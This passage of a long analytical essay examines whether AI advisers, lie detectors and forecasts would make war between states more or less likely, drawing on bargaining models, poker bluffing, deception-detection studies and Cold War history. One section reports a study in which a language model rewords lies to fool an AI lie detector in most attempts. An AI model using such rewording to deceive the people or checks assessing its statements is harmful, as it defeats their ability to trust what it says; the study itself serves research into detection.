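| Forecaster's accuracy | Risk of war if B is resolute with probability 0.25 | Risk of war if B is resolute with probability 0.6 |
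|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 25% | 0% |
| 65% | 25% | 21% |
| 80% | 5% | 12% |
| 95% | 1.25% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the two kinds of dispute were equally common, a forecaster with 65 per cent accuracy would raise the overall risk of war from 12.5 to 23 per cent, while one with 80 per cent accuracy would lower it to 8.5 per cent. Real disputes may not divide evenly. If most stay peaceful today because states are wary of a tough opponent, then most resemble the case in which A starts out cautious, where an imperfect forecaster can only raise the risk of war.

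### Information about strength

Doubt about a rival's strength is harder to deal with than doubt about its resolve. In the example, a mediator could propose 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which A and either kind of B would prefer to war. War happens only because A can hold out for a larger share.

Suppose instead that A knows B's cost of war is 0.1 but doesn't know how strong B is. A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one, and considers them equally likely. A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, so it won't let A have more than 0.4. But A's average chance of winning is 0.55, so it expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from war. No single division satisfies both A and a strong B, and a mediator can't offer better terms to a strong B alone, because a weak B would claim to be strong.

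Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) proves that when two sides are unsure of each other's strength and war would do them little enough damage, some risk of war remains under every possible bargaining procedure, as long as agreements are voluntary and no outsider pays to support a settlement. When each side is unsure only of how much damage war would do to the other, some procedures always keep the peace. An AI adviser that could measure military strength might therefore remove an obstacle to peace that diplomacy alone can't.

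A little information about strength can still make war more likely. In *Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015), A begins with no idea of its chance of winning, which could be anything from 0 to 1, while B knows the true figure. A then receives one piece of good or bad news, and good news is more likely when its true chance is higher. If war costs each side 0.1, A would demand 0.9 without any news, and the risk of war would be as high as 80 per cent because A starts out completely ignorant. After bad news A lowers its demand to 0.7, but the risk rises to 84 per cent, because B is now so likely to be strong that it will probably reject even the lower demand.

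After good news, the same formulas put the risk at about 67 per cent. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk falls to about 76 per cent. In this example, the forecaster would make peace more likely overall, even though half of its reports would make a crisis worse. Fey also shows that, for some values of the costs and of A's true strength, A can receive many such reports and still be almost certain to end up in more danger than if it had received none. With enough reports, however, the risk eventually falls to zero.

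Arena and Wolford (2012) ask whether a state would choose to gather information that might have this effect. In their model, as Fey describes it, a state decides how much to spend on arms and how much on intelligence about its opponent's strength, and spending more on intelligence brings a more accurate report. A rational state may choose a level of spending at which some reports would make war more likely than if it had gathered no intelligence. It might do so because, as in the example with the 80 per cent forecaster, the state that buys the intelligence keeps the gains from bolder demands, while its rival suffers part of the losses from the extra wars.

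States also need to learn about themselves. Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In the model by Gibilisco and colleagues, state B can secretly spend resources to find out its own strength before state A makes an offer. If learning takes a lot of resources, B doesn't do it. Both sides are then equally uncertain about B's strength, and A offers just enough to keep the peace. If learning takes few resources, B always learns, and it fights when it turns out to be strong enough to reject A's offer.

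War is most likely when learning its own strength has a moderate cost for B, because A can't tell whether B has done so. A may then make a low offer that an informed B would often accept because it has found that it is weak. If B hasn't learned its strength, it assumes that it is average and fights. AI war games and simulations could make this learning cheaper. If a state can't afford it today, a fall in price might first increase the danger of war and then reduce it, though not to as low a level as when neither side knew anything.

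### Knowing what victory is worth

An AI adviser could also help a government estimate how much a disputed strait or province would be worth to it, after subtracting the costs of taking and holding it. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies what happens when both sides estimate this value more accurately but learn nothing about each other.

In their game, two sides escalate a confrontation until one concedes or a disaster that neither controls strikes, such as a limited clash turning into nuclear war. The side that concedes gets 1, the other gets 1 plus its gain from prevailing, and both get 0 if disaster strikes. "Peace" means that one side concedes before disaster. Each side has only an estimate of its own gain, and the two gains are unrelated.

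Suppose each side's true gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A government that knows only this will estimate its gain at the average, 5, while a fully informed government knows its exact gain, which might be 2 or 9. Better information in this sense spreads out a side's estimates without making it more optimistic on average.

Without information, a side that holds out a moment longer may gain 5 if its rival concedes, or lose the safe payoff of 1 if disaster strikes. For waiting and conceding to be equally attractive, the rival must be one fifth as likely to concede in that moment as disaster is to strike. The same holds for the other side, so a concession by either side is two fifths as likely as disaster. The chance of peace, meaning that a concession comes before disaster, is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or 0.286.

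When both sides know their true gains, the chance of peace rises to 0.533. A government that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, and one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The early concessions matter more because a single concession ends the confrontation. Sorokin and Winter prove that this remains true after both sides adjust their strategies, and that both sides are better off on average. The effect is smaller when less is at stake. If gains run from 0 to 1, the chance of peace rises only from 0.800 to 0.873.

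Higher stakes have the opposite effect. In one of the paper's examples, the average gain from winning rises from one half to two thirds because low gains become rarer. The chance of peace falls from 0.87 to 0.81, and both sides end up worse off even though winning is worth more. An adviser that corrected random errors about the value of a prize would therefore help, but one that showed both governments that the prize was bigger than they had thought would make disaster more likely. In a rivalry over AI itself, better forecasts could easily show both governments that the prize is bigger than they had thought.

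Better information is less certain to help when only one side gets it. If the two sides start out equally well informed, a small improvement for one raises the chance of peace by half as much as the same improvement for both. If they start out unequally informed, improving one side's information can lower the chance of peace. In Sorokin and Winter's example, B knows its gain exactly, while A's estimates are almost always close to the average. A then concedes almost at once against most opponents, and peace is nearly certain. Better information for A can make peace less likely, because A no longer concedes so readily. Sorokin and Winter have not settled whether a large one-sided improvement from an equal start could also lower the chance of peace, though their numerical searches found no such case.

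The game also leaves out bargaining, since a side can only concede or carry on, and the result doesn't cover facts that matter to both sides, such as how much oil lies under a disputed sea. The result does suggest that a government could make a confrontation safer by using AI to question its own ambitions, which requires no access to its rival's secrets. Better early warning that only slows the approach of disaster doesn't make peace more likely in this game, because both sides respond by escalating further.

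### Can both sides expect to win?

Blainey's explanation of war has a logical problem. If two rational governments both expect to do well from a war, each should wonder what the other knows. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then decide whether to bet on who has the higher number. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee.

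If Alice considers only her own die, she will bet if she rolls a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob will reason the same way, so if he agrees to bet, he must have at least a 4. Alice therefore can't win with a 4 and shouldn't bet with one. Bob won't bet with a 4 either, so a 5 can't win. That leaves only a 6, and if both have a 6 they tie and waste the fee, so they never bet.

Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism can't cause a war between rational governments if certain conditions hold. The two governments must share the same starting beliefs and differ only in the information they have received since. It must be openly known that war is coming, and either side must be able to stop it by choosing to negotiate. The result still holds under some failures of reasoning, such as ignoring bad news.

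Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reject the assumption that either side can stop the war, because it lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. They build a model in which a state content with the present division can always reopen talks. That state never concedes anything, because its rival can't fight without its consent, and they call this result "substantively silly".

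Slantchev and Tarar show that in the usual bargaining model, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic. This is also true of A and B, who go to war when A is confident enough that B is irresolute to demand 0.9, and B is in fact resolute enough to refuse. Fey and Ramsay reply that A stops being optimistic as soon as B refuses, and would withdraw the demand if it still could. Slantchev and Tarar answer that with three or more possible levels of strength, A may remain hopeful even after a refusal, and that real crises have deadlines. In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay argue that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

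The disagreement is partly over how to define optimism, but more importantly over whether a state that wants war needs its rival's agreement. An attacker usually doesn't, so Slantchev and Tarar's version is closer to most real crises. The dice game still shows that anyone with a private forecast of victory should treat a rival's willingness to fight as evidence against that forecast. Fearon observed that leaders seem not to reason this way. An AI adviser could do it for them, but it could prevent a war only if it did so while they could still change course.

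### Would rivals' AI advisers agree?

Kreps argues that rivals would be less likely to misread each other in a crisis if AI gave them similar forecasts. She sees this as a benefit of AI's tendency to make things uniform, which critics often complain about in writing and art. She also acknowledges the risk that governments treat a shared forecast as neutral truth and all repeat its mistakes.

However, a shared mistake need not lead to war, because agreement between the two sides' forecasts can matter more for peace than their accuracy. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6, but both sides' advisers put it at 0.8. With costs of 0.1 each, both governments believe that any division giving A between 0.7 and 0.9 is better than war. They might settle on 0.8 for A, which avoids war but leaves B with 0.2, when it could have expected 0.3 from fighting.

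Advisers with different information may reason perfectly well and still disagree. A's adviser might know about a new missile, while B's adviser knows about hidden defences. Each could then be so optimistic about its own side's chances that no deal would satisfy both governments. Sharing those facts would bring the forecasts together, but it could also help the other side win, which is why Japan could not explain its plans to Russia before the war of 1904.

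Better AI should reduce disagreements that come from poor reasoning about public facts. But it would also help each side understand the significance of its own secrets, which could drive their forecasts further apart. A leader who trusted an adviser with an excellent record might also be slower to treat a rival's confidence as a sign that the adviser could be wrong.

No experiment appears to have measured which effect is larger. Two governments might disagree just because they bought different models, as Payne's games suggest. Researchers could isolate the effect of secrets by giving two copies of one model the same public record but different secret files, then measuring how far apart their forecasts moved.

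## Would bluffing end if AI could see through it?

A detector that exposed every bluff would prevent the wars that start because one side misjudges the other's resolve. But irresolute states would lose the better terms they get when a rival can't tell them from resolute ones. Those states would try to defeat the detector, and they have good ways to do so for some kinds of information.

In the earlier example, A doesn't know whether B is resolute, with a cost of war of 0.1, or irresolute, with a cost of 0.3. With a perfect detector, A demands 0.7 of the prize from a resolute B and 0.9 from an irresolute one. B accepts in either case, so there is no war.

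| Chance that B is resolute | Detector? | Risk of war | A's average result | Resolute B gets | Irresolute B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 25% | 0.80 | 0.3, by fighting | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 0% | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | No | 0% | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0% | 0.78 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

When B is resolute with probability 0.25, the detector prevents a war in a quarter of disputes, and A gets everything saved by avoiding war. When the probability is 0.6, A would make the safe demand even without the detector, so there is no war to prevent. The detector only cuts an irresolute B's share from 0.3 to 0.1, which moves an average of 0.08 from B to A.

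B gains nothing from peace here because A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If B could make counter-offers, it might keep part of the savings. But an irresolute B that A would otherwise have treated cautiously could still lose up to 0.2 if exposed, and would give up nearly that much to stay hidden.

AI that exposes bluffs might also remove some reasons for war that the example leaves out. Fearon notes that a state may fight rather than make a concession that would lead others to think it is unwilling to fight, which is how some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam. A rising state may even seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. Such wars would have little point if every government could already measure the state's strength and resolve.

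### Forces and secret weapons

Deployed forces are the easiest kind of private information for AI to uncover, because it can find and count ships, bases and massed troops in satellite images. Their quality is harder to judge. According to Fearon, before Japan's 1904 war with Russia, Japanese leaders knew much better than most European governments how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army. The main exception was Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally and so could observe the army more closely.

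Secret capabilities are a harder problem still, because a state may lose them by revealing them. Suppose B has a hidden weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, but A could neutralise the weapon if it knew about it. Unaware of the weapon, A demands 0.7. B can accept the remaining 0.3, or fight for an expected 0.5, which is 0.6 minus the 0.1 it loses by fighting. If B revealed the weapon, A would neutralise it, and B would still get only 0.3, so B keeps the secret and fights. If A's AI found the weapon first, there would be peace, but B would be worse off by 0.2.

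In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) study this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if the capability can be duplicated, and if the rival may not be able to counter it. This qualifies earlier research, which mostly held that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities.

States also reveal secret weapons during crises. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three reasons they might do so: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The third makes a display hard to interpret, since a state may show off a new weapon because the rest of its forces are doing badly.

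### Can AI tell when a leader is lying?

Resolve leaves few physical traces, so a government might use AI to judge whether a rival's leaders mean what they say. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on software that looks for lies in text. Average accuracy across 3,653 models was 74.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is only slightly better than the best methods in which people score statements by hand, and large language models have not improved on it.

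Even that figure may be too high to expect against a rival. Researchers had tested only about a quarter of the models on data independent of their training data, and accuracy was about five percentage points lower in those tests. Only one report in eight used statements whose truth could be fully checked. The most common material was fake reviews, which bear little resemblance to a threat that a government has repeatedly revised.

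The models in that review were mostly trained for the task. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) instead tested four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements. The statements included court testimony and students' denials of cheating. The models were right in 54.6 per cent of 39,200 judgements, about the same as people.

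Markowitz and Levine also told the models to apply different theories of deception. The models judged 32 per cent of statements truthful under one theory and 88 per cent under another, but their accuracy changed little. A government's instructions could therefore make its AI adviser more trusting or more suspicious without making it any better at spotting lies. Stronger models than these four were available by late 2026 and might do better.

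Like the imperfect forecaster described earlier, a detector with 74.4 per cent accuracy could make war more likely. If B is resolute with probability 0.6, the detector would raise the risk from zero to about 15 per cent.

Leaders might not follow a good detector either. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector that was right either 54 or 89 per cent of the time. People followed the more accurate version more closely. But they departed further from a verdict the more confident it was, especially when it accused someone of lying, and their changes either made the results worse or had no effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, described earlier, people who knew a little about AI had the opposite problem and deferred to it too much.

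Checking a rival's interests may work better than studying its words. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then move at the same time. Their system uses a strong game-playing AI to estimate three things about a proposal:

- how much the recipient would gain if both players kept to it
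- how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it
- how much the sender would gain by tricking the recipient into going along

A classifier then combines these estimates with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, 95 per cent of the messages it flagged were lies. A small language model that judged the messages directly flagged nearly half of the 1,000. The 95 per cent figure doesn't reflect how many lies the system missed. It also comes from a game in which everyone can see the board and the AI has a good idea of what each position is worth to each player, whereas a government may still be trying to find out what its rival stands to gain or lose.

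This method also wouldn't help A much. A already knows that B has an interest in claiming to be resolute, and confirming that interest doesn't show whether the claim is true. A leader may also sincerely threaten war today and back down next week, and no lie detector could predict that change because the leader wasn't lying.

### Why perfect players still bluff

Better reasoning doesn't end bluffing as long as the facts stay hidden. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* describes a simple model in which one player holds a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose, and only that player knows which. Say the pot is 100 and the player can bet another 100. The opponent can then fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

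A call wins 200 against a bluff and loses 100 against a strong hand. If a share b of all bets are bluffs, a call brings in an average of

200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

which is zero when b is one third. If fewer bets than this were bluffs, the opponent would always fold, and the player could profit by bluffing more. If more were bluffs, the opponent would always call. One bet in three should therefore be a bluff. The magazine Card Player gives the general rule, which is to divide the bet by the pot plus twice the bet. A bet of half the pot should be a bluff one time in four.

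The opponent should call half the time, so that a bluff wins 100 as often as it loses 100. Suppose the player is dealt a winner a quarter of the time. Under the formula in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, the player should then bluff with one losing hand in six. These bluffs only break even, but they lead the opponent to call half of the bets the player makes with winning hands. The player averages 37.5 a hand as a result, compared with 25 if the cards were face up.

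Making bluffs unprofitable would therefore not end bluffing. In poker, a bluff against a perfect opponent earns nothing on average, but a player who never bluffed would earn less from strong hands. Bluffing would end only if players could see each other's cards.

An AI that could partly read the cards would make bluffs rarer. Suppose it can tell a bluff from a strong hand 75 per cent of the time. The opponent folds whenever the AI reads a strong hand, and calls two thirds of the time when it reads a bluff. By the same reasoning as before, the right share of bluffs falls from one bet in three to one in seven. At 95 per cent accuracy, it falls to one in 39.

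The opponent would also challenge strong hands less often, calling one strong bet in six at 75 per cent accuracy instead of one in two. In a crisis, there would be fewer fights with states that were not bluffing. In the dispute between A and B, such fights can instead become more common, because A may start out too cautious to challenge B at all.

### Choices that stay unpredictable

A state can also create new uncertainty. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets, then decide how much to arm before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

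A simpler case, in which only B chooses whether to arm, shows how this can happen. B would win a war with probability 0.2 without new arms. Arming takes 0.2 from B's payoff and raises its chance of winning to 0.7. War takes 0.1 from each side's payoff, as before, so B accepts any demand up to 0.9 if unarmed and up to 0.4 if armed.

If A expected B to arm, it would demand only 0.4, and B could get the same terms without paying to arm. If A expected B not to arm, it would demand 0.9, and B would do better to arm in secret and fight. Neither plan is therefore stable if A can predict it. In the stable outcome, B arms with probability 5/7 (about 71 per cent) and A demands 0.9 in 40 per cent of cases. War breaks out when A makes that demand of an armed B, which happens about 29 per cent of the time.

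An AI that understood B perfectly would predict that B arms 71 per cent of the time, which A has already taken into account. Seeing the weapons would be much more useful. B would then always arm, A would demand 0.4, and there would be no war. B averages 0.4 either way, so in this case it would lose nothing by letting A watch. But a promise to arm would not be enough, because B could save 0.2 by breaking it.

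*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) reaches a similar result for military build-ups that would shift the balance of power. In the model, peace holds when rivals can see these build-ups perfectly. When they can't, a rival may attack without firm evidence that a build-up is happening, so secrecy can endanger the state that relies on it.

### Fooling the rival's AI

A state that knows its rival uses a lie detector can word its statements to pass. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested this with a detector that was 78 per cent accurate. They chose statements it had classified correctly and with high confidence. They then gave people and a language model, Llama 3.3, up to ten tries at rewording each statement to reverse the verdict without changing the meaning.

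| | Lies reworded to pass as true | True statements reworded to pass as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

Llama needed only 2.4 attempts on average to get its best result with lies. Its failure with true statements matters less for bluffing, since a state seldom wants its true threats to look false. It might matter to a state trying to hide its resolve before a surprise attack.

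The attackers saw the detector's verdict and its confidence after every attempt. A foreign ministry wouldn't normally get that feedback from a rival's intelligence service, so 90.6 per cent is probably too high for that setting. But a government that had bought the same model as its rival, or stolen a copy of the rival's, could test its statements privately before releasing them.

Deceiving an AI about physical things usually takes more work than deceiving it about resolve. A state can reword a threat in seconds, but to make a satellite analyst overcount its tanks, it must build convincing dummies, then move and supply them as if they were real. An AI that compared satellite images with fuel deliveries and radio traffic would be even harder to fool. False data is therefore likely to protect secrets about resolve better than secrets about large forces.

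### Paying to be believed

A state whose rival doesn't believe its words can send a costly signal instead. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by paying for something, such as a mobilisation, whether or not a challenge follows. A leader can also tie their own hands, for instance by making a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking.

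Suppose B holds an island that A will try to take only if it thinks B would give it up. A resolute B values the island at 1 and expects a payoff of 0.4 from fighting for it. An irresolute B values it at 0.3 and would give it up if challenged. Preventing the challenge is therefore worth 0.6 to the resolute B but only 0.3 to the irresolute one. If mobilising lowers B's payoff by 0.4, it is worthwhile only for the resolute B, so A can infer from it that B is resolute. An AI that could measure resolve directly would let the resolute B avoid that loss.

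The signal stops working if it costs too little. If automation cut the cost of the mobilisation to 0.2, an irresolute B would mobilise too, and A would learn nothing. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) find a similar limit for reassuring signals in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*. Aggressive states copy signals that cost too little, and nobody sends signals that cost too much. At costs in between, private reassurance makes conflict less likely to begin. But if such messages can leak, a failed attempt at reconciliation may leave a public record that makes later distrust permanent. AI that helped outsiders uncover secret diplomacy could increase this danger.

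A leader who ties their hands with a pledge loses nothing if the rival never issues a challenge. In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. But tying hands creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made the pledge can't easily back down. Slantchev describes a similar danger with military moves, in which an uncertain state commits so many forces that it ties its own hands.

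In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, sinking costs or tying hands. Real leaders sometimes do, and Fearon treats this as a puzzle. People may also be poor at reading signals. In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), sinking costs and tying hands made a threat more credible only when the costs were high. Only one of the four methods tested helped even when the cost was small. In that method, the sender pays a cost now but can recover it by carrying out the threat.

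According to the essay on AI prediction services and war mentioned earlier, a government might be able to make a credible threat in private if its rival could use AI to predict that voters would support it. That would avoid a public confrontation in which neither leader can back down. But a forecast that the public was divided or likely to change its mind would weaken the threat.

### When silence reveals weakness

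If a state can prove its strength, its rival may not need a bluff detector. Suppose state B's chance of winning is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, each equally likely, and its rival A gives B a share equal to A's best estimate of that chance. If every type of B stays silent, each gets the average, 0.4. The strongest B would rather prove its strength and get 0.6. A then knows that a silent B's chance is 0.2 or 0.4, so it offers a silent B only 0.3. The middle B now does better by proving its strength too, because it then gets 0.4. Only the weakest B stays silent, so A can infer that a silent B's chance is 0.2.

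Economists call this process unravelling. AI could encourage it by letting A reliably check B's evidence, so that B's refusal to provide any would look like an admission of weakness.

Unravelling may stop early or never start if proving strength reduces it. If showing its evidence lowered B's chance of winning by 0.15, the strongest B would still show it and get 0.45. The middle B would stay silent, because it would get 0.3 by hiding with the weakest but only 0.25 by showing its evidence. If the loss were 0.25, no B would show its evidence. Japan was in this position in 1904. A confidential mediator might be able to confirm a state's strength without passing on its secrets.

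A also learns little from B's silence if A isn't sure that B has any proof to give. B can let inspectors count its missiles, but it has no comparable way to prove what its leaders would do in a crisis. The same is true if a strong state has nothing to gain by coming forward. In the example with one take-it-or-leave-it demand, a resolute B ends up with 0.3 whether or not A knows its type, so even a slight disadvantage to disclosure would keep it silent.

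### Great powers and weaker states

The essay on AI prediction services argues that better prediction is unlikely to reduce private information between great powers, because military strength and the costs of war are hard to predict but easy to misrepresent. It also argues that great powers would find new ways to hide this information, just as states may have turned to new forms of secrecy and espionage after satellites exposed their territory. According to the essay, better prediction would probably make war between a great power and a small one less likely, assuming only the great power gets much better at predicting, but would make little difference between two great powers.

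There is good reason to doubt that AI could see through bluffs about resolve. Lie detectors are weak, a language model can often fool one, and leaders may not know what they will choose in the future. The doubt is less convincing for large deployed forces, which are expensive to disguise. Meirowitz and Sartori's result supports the claim that states will try to create uncertainty, but it depends on states being able to hide what they build. Two great powers might therefore learn much more about each other's forces while remaining nearly as unsure of each other's resolve.

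The essay is more hopeful about small powers, but it overlooks who benefits from the peace. A small power that can no longer hide its reluctance to fight may avoid war only by accepting a share of 0.1 where it used to get 0.3. The essay also notes that small powers may be less able to protect themselves by acting unpredictably, in which case attackers would lose less by fighting them. If A's loss from war fell from 0.1 to 0.05, A would make the risky demand whenever the chance of a resolute B was below 57 per cent, up from 50 per cent. Any remaining doubt about a small power's resolve would then be more likely to lead to war.

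## What happened when earlier tools made rivals easier to watch and predict?

Reconnaissance satellites probably made large surprise attacks less attractive, but they also exposed weaker states that were bluffing. A Soviet computer model that treated American strength as a sign of coming attack may have frightened Soviet officials, though historians disagree about how much it mattered. In 2022, an accurate public forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not prevent it.

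### Satellites and surprise attacks

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They found that militarised disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and that the effect was strongest when both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke report that the result holds after accounting for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

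Their explanation is that satellites can see an army massing for an invasion, so the defender can prepare, and the attacker knows this. A defender that sees no attack coming also has less reason to strike first out of fear. Human spies are useless once the other side identifies them, but a state can admit that it is watching from space and carry on watching. Both sides can therefore take the same facts into account when they bargain.

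Satellites also help an attacker choose targets, so it is less obvious why an attacker's satellites should be associated with peace. Early and Gartzke argue that a military advantage tends to win concessions without a war if everyone can see it and nobody can easily undo it. Some of the peace may therefore come from weaker states giving way, as B did in the earlier example when its lack of resolve was exposed. A count of violent disputes doesn't include those concessions.

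The main objection is that satellite owners differ from other states in more than having satellites. The first two, the United States and the Soviet Union, were superpowers with large nuclear arsenals, which are often given as the reason they never fought each other directly. A general measure of power may not capture the effect of those arsenals. If such differences explained the result, satellites would appear to promote peace whether their owners were attackers or targets, which is what the study found. A stronger test would compare states whose satellites reached orbit with similar states whose launches failed.

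Some aggression may also have changed form. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote for Good Authority, a political science site, that Russia had used unmarked troops in Ukraine in 2014 to keep the advantage of surprise and avoid an open attack. A tool that makes large invasions harder to hide could lead states to attempt smaller ones that are easier to deny.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief with false boasts. In February 1960, a CIA memorandum estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs by 1961, according to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023). The first successful American reconnaissance satellite returned its photographs that August. US intelligence used satellite evidence to cut the estimate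 to between 10 and 25, and the United States was in fact ahead.

Spy planes had already corrected a similar mistake about bombers. In 1956, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had about 100 new M-4 long-range bombers, but photographs of the main Soviet bomber bases showed none. The flights violated Soviet airspace, so President Eisenhower couldn't publish the evidence. Members of Congress weren't allowed to know where the figures came from, so they doubted them and kept military spending high.

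Muszyński-Sulima argues that satellites calmed the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Earlier, some American officers had wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and President Truman's private journals show that he had seriously considered it. Satellite images ended serious discussion of such an attack by showing that the Soviet threat was much smaller than Americans had feared. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, images of Eastern Europe showed only limited military preparations, so President Kennedy could judge that the Soviet Union was not getting ready for a major war.

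The evidence that satellites slowed the arms race is weaker. US military spending fell as a share of the economy between about 1962 and 1965, but economic growth could have contributed to that. Muszyński-Sulima also says the American strategic arsenal began to shrink. The figures given for 1964 and 1965 show bombers falling from 1,100 to 800, but ICBMs rising from 860 to 935.

Better knowledge also made the United States more confident in bargaining. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described America's nuclear superiority. His speech undercut Khrushchev's bluff, but it also made Soviet inferiority public. Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba the following year, and one common explanation is that he wanted to narrow the gap quickly. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so the exposed bluff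 can't be the whole explanation. Still, a state whose bluff is exposed may try to acquire the strength it had pretended to have. The simplest bargaining examples leave out this danger because they treat B's strength as fixed.

Satellites that count missiles can also help an enemy target them. In *Hunting the Red Bear*, an article the Space Policy Institute announced in 2024, Aaron Bateman examines how reconnaissance helped make American conventional and nuclear targeting more flexible late in the Cold War. A state that expects its rival to find its weapons may feel pressure to use them early.

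Correcting the mistaken belief in a missile gap seems, on balance, to have made an American attack less likely, because the case for attacking had rested on fear. The United States did not use its newly discovered superiority to start a war, although it did use it as leverage in diplomacy.

The United States found it easier to count Soviet missiles than to predict how many the Soviet Union would build. In 1964, a CIA estimate suggested that Soviet leaders had ruled out trying to match the American arsenal because they knew the United States would detect the effort and respond. By 1972, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

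### The Soviet model of a nuclear attack

The Soviet Union built a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", to warn it when the danger of an American nuclear attack was growing. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model. The US government partly declassified the report in 2015.

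Analysts at the KGB, the Soviet security service, assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior, so they used a model to measure superiority. The model, in use from 1979 according to the Board, combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The data reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership body, reportedly received results every month.

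| Soviet strength, with US strength set at 100 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage in the report also mentions a Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling that low. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model, and could not tell how much the model influenced the leaders' thinking. The Board suspected that Soviet leaders might have trusted a numerical model because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

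Even with perfect data, the score could not show whether American leaders wanted a war. The model's designers had assumed that a country with military superiority was more likely to attack, but they had reason to doubt this. In 1964, the United States had more than 800 ICBMs, while the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 197 missiles able to reach America, and the United States did not attack.

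The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. From February 1983, its stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Moscow later told the London station to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. Officers there doubted that an attack was coming but sent what Moscow wanted. In March 1984, they took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable. Moscow praised another report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. The Board describes a cycle in which the leaders' fears produced more reports, which added to those fears.

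Weak evidence can add up to a false alarm if an analyst counts it more than once. Suppose that blood drives make the news in 30 per cent of weeks before a war and in 25 per cent of peaceful weeks. One such story should raise an estimated risk of war from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. If an analyst received the same story in 20 reports and treated each as independent evidence, the estimate would rise to 16 per cent. An AI adviser that read thousands of copied news stories would have to avoid the same mistake.

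In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise to practise the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. The Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, but found it hard to judge how worried. It thought American intelligence had erred the other way by confidently dismissing Soviet talk of war as propaganda in two 1984 estimates.

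The Board recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation, estimate its probability and consider the harm from wrongly rejecting it. For example, if there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival fears an attack, and ignoring a real fear would do 10 units of harm, then ignoring the possibility has an expected harm of 2 units. If changing an exercise would do only 1 unit of harm, the change is worthwhile even though the rival probably does not fear an attack.

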